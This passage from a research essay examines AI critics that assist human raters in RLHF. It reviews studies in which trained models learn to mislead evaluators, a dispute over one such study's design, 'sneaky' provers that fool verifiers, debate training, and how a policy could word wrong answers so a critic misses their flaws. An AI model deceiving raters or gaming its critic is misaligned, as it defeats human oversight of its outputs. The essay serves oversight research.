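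Another result bears on how developers should test critics. Earlier researchers built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to recognize flawed programs. It scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write such programs when given a trigger, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own RLHF-trained model, and it did little better than guessing. CriticGPT learned mostly from planted bugs, so its success at finding them is also weak evidence that it can find bugs that survive training.

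### A dispute about the story task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment's code made misleading answers much more likely than ordinary RLHF would.

Chandna and his co-authors found that the reward models scored answers about the stories without seeing the stories, so they couldn't reliably reward correctness. The policy saw only the opening of each story during training. According to GPT-4o, that opening was too short to settle the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. A policy in this position can learn only to sound right. When Chandna and his co-authors reran the original setup with the general reward model, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the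 time.

They then corrected that setup by giving the policy and the reward model the full story, switching to a newer model that could read it, and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original decline.

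According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the missing information part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is true of many raters, but it is a weaker defense of a policy that can't read the story it is answering questions about. The original paper mentions neither limit.

The rerun had no human raters, so it doesn't show how the policy would affect people. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. Chandna and his co-authors also didn't rerun the programming experiment, or the story setting with the task-specific reward model. In the programming experiment's code, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens (words or parts of words). That limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters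 found hard to follow. Even so, the programming reward came from tests that ran the program, so it had some connection with correctness, which makes the 18.3-point rise better evidence about RLHF than the 24.1-point rise.

In the rerun, the policy and the reward model both had access to the story again, and training improved correctness instead of rewarding bluffing. This is mildly encouraging for AI critics, because a critic that shows a rater the decisive passage might have a similar effect. But since both models regained the story at the same time, we can't tell how much of the gain came from better-informed rewards.

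### Selecting answers by their critiques

Saunders and colleagues studied the same problem with selection tests, which take fewer resources than training. Choosing summaries by their critiques may have worked less well with eight candidates than with four. Critiques also separated honest summaries from misleading ones less well than the model's direct estimate of flaws did.

These results are hints about training. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes, and keeping the best of $N$ makes any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely:

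$$\Pr[\text{the kept answer is } y] \le N\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

Suppose one answer in a million has a flaw that the critic doesn't report and the rater doesn't notice. Best-of-eight sampling will select such an answer at most eight times in a million, but training can keep raising its probability until the policy writes it regularly. A good result with eight candidates is therefore weak evidence of what happens after long training. A clear drop with eight would be more worrying, because even light selection would have exposed the weakness.

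The comparison of honest and misleading summaries also resembles RLHF less than it seems to, because a model judged the critiques in place of a human rater. The test may also have understated how much critiques help. Saunders and colleagues point out that the people who labeled flaws in summaries may have made mostly careless mistakes. Such mistakes cancel out over many labels, so a model that learns to estimate flaws directly can become more accurate than the people who labeled its training data. Critiques should help more when people all make the same mistake, because collecting more labels doesn't remove it.

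### Checkers and opponents that improve with training

Other experiments trained models to persuade a checker. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. A small verifier model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers repeated this cycle, training the verifier on the provers' newer solutions.

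The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People who had taken no part in the training checked solutions under time pressure, and as training went on they became more accurate on the helpful prover's work and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Solutions that were easy for a model to check were also easier for people to check, and wrong solutions that fooled a model also fooled people more often.

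The last finding matters for AI critics because a wrong answer that training has fitted to an AI checker may also mislead the human, in which case the critic and the rater would fail on the same answers. The encouraging half of the result depends on the known answers, which were used to train the verifier to recognize correct answers and the helpful prover to give them. Without them, the verifier could have learned only from people's verdicts.

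*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a training method that needed no gold labels. Two copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B, debated questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers had trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. They did this partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though consultants were right only half the time.

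1. The debater writes alternative speeches for the same side of a question.
2. The researchers estimate how confident the judge will be in that side at the end of the debate. This confidence is the speech's reward, $r$.
3. Training teaches the debater to prefer one speech $y_0$ over another $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\gamma r(y_0)-\gamma r(y_1))$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\gamma$ sets how much a difference in reward counts.

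The debaters were rewarded only for persuading the judge, yet the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate after they were trained, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained consultants to persuade the judge with no opponent present. Earlier attempts to train debaters hadn't significantly raised judges' accuracy either, so the result is notable even though the gain is small.

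Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training against a judge who has help, because each debater learned to persuade while its opponent learned to object. It suggests that such training does not have to produce increasingly deceptive models. But the judge was a model, and software confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. The researchers also assigned each debater a side, so the debaters never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one that would please the judge more, a choice that a policy in RLHF makes in every answer.

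Newer methods for training critics, such as Critique-RL and ReCrit, may produce better critics, but they don't test how a policy would learn to persuade a human who reads the critics' comments.

### The critic inside a single step

Single-step training removes the reward for preparing a rater to approve later answers, but it still rewards influencing the critic, because the critic comments before the rater gives her approval, within the same step. If $c(y)$ is the critique that answer $y$ receives, the policy's reward is $r(y, c(y))$. The answer affects this reward directly, when the rater reads it, and also through the critique.

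Suppose that raters approve a wrong answer 20% of the time when the critic identifies its flaw and 80% when it doesn't. If the critic identifies the flaw 70% of the time, the answer's expected approval is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.38$. Rewording the answer might lower the critic's success rate to 40% without making the answer more persuasive to a rater who reads it without the critique. Expected approval would then rise to 0.56. The policy receives this gain of 0.18 immediately, so ignoring later rewards in training doesn't reduce it. If raters approve right answers 90% of the time, the policy would gain far more from answering correctly than from rewording a wrong answer. The incentive to word answers so that the critic misses their flaws therefore matters most on problems the policy can't solve.

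Single-step training helps if the critic remembers earlier answers. A policy might then gain by making the critic more lenient about its next answer, but single-step training doesn't reinforce this because the reward comes later.

How much the policy can gain within the step depends on what the critic is trying to do. With $q(y)$ again standing for the answer's true quality, the room to oversell satisfies

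$$\max_y \min_c\,[r(y,c)-q(y)] \;\le\; \max_y\,[r(y,c(y))-q(y)] \;\le\; \max_y \max_c\,[r(y,c)-q(y)].$$

The middle quantity applies to a fixed critic. The left one applies to a critic that always writes the most damaging critique it can, and the right one to a critic that shares the policy's reward and so writes whatever gets the most approval.

**A fixed critic** behaves the same way throughout training, so what developers learn about it beforehand stays true. But its blind spots also stay the same, and the longer training continues, the more chances the policy has to find answers whose flaws the critic misses. Testing the critic on the original policy's answers won't reveal this problem.

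Developers can retrain the critic on the policy's latest answers. This can teach it to catch flaws it used to miss, provided that someone recognizes them. If the rater and the critic both miss a flaw, the rater marks the answer as good, and retraining on that verdict teaches the critic not to report the flaw. Developers can address this by having experts with more time check a sample of approved answers and by training the critic on the flaws they find.

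McAleese and colleagues did something similar with CriticGPT. Contractors planted bugs and tried to hide them from a critic, which the researchers updated twice during collection. As a result, many of the later bugs were ones an early CriticGPT had trouble finding. The contractors already knew what they had planted, so they didn't have to recognize the bugs unaided. But a policy trained for approval might produce flaws that nobody would think to plant.

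Critics may also improve more slowly than the models they critique. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found flaws in the largest models' summaries about 20% less often than in the smallest models', and the remaining flaws were harder for critics to describe. The larger models' ability to critique their own work still improved faster than their work became hard to critique, but the researchers saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental.

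Retraining a critic only to lower approval moves it towards the left of the inequality, which limits overselling. But the room to undersell then becomes $\max_y\,[q(y)-\min_c r(y,c)]$, the largest value any choice of critiques could produce, so retraining also needs a penalty for false objections.

**A critic that shares the policy's reward** gives raters no protection if training succeeds completely. The critic could always write nothing, so if raters treat silence like having no critic, the policy can oversell its answers at least as much as it could to a rater working alone. If the critic also reassures raters successfully, the policy can oversell even more. Developers might create this problem by accident if they used one model for both roles and trained it on the rater's final approval, since training could reward lenient critiques along with persuasive answers.

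### Training with and without critiques

None of these experiments trained a policy on the judgments of people who had read critiques. Comparing policies trained with and without critiques would show whether critiques make raters harder or easier to persuade, but McAleese and colleagues thought that comparison too expensive.

A fair comparison would start both runs from the same policy and give both groups of raters the same total time, because reading critiques takes time that an unassisted rater could spend on another answer. Developers would also need to repeat the cycle of collecting verdicts and training on them. In the first cycle, raters judge answers from a policy that has not yet adapted to the critic, so the critic's weaknesses may appear only in later cycles, after the policy has learned from the verdicts of assisted raters.

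After training, the researchers would compare both policies' answers with gold labels. They would also have new raters judge answers from each policy, some with the critic and some without. They would need to measure correctness and false acceptance separately, because a critic could reduce the number of wrong answers while making the remaining ones harder to reject, as in the worked example. They would also need to measure false rejection, because assisted raters might train the policy to avoid correct but unusual solutions that attract complaints.

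McAleese and colleagues point out that finding the best balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones would require a separate training run for each balance tested. Comparing CriticGPT's four length settings with unassisted raters would require five runs, one for each setting and one with unassisted raters.

If each run used 10,000 verdicts on programs at ten minutes each, it would take almost 1,700 hours of raters' time, compared with 150 hours for all of Wen and colleagues' human study. A smaller experiment could use a narrow task and weaker policies. Saunders and colleagues suggest having more knowledgeable people supply the gold labels while people with less time or expertise act as raters. This would make the comparison possible on work that no program can check.

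Replacing the human raters with language models would cost even less, but the models would have to respond to critiques as people do, and the simulated people in the warden experiment followed advice too readily. A policy trained on verdicts from simulated raters would learn mainly how to influence the critic. With human verdicts, it would also learn when people ignore the critic.
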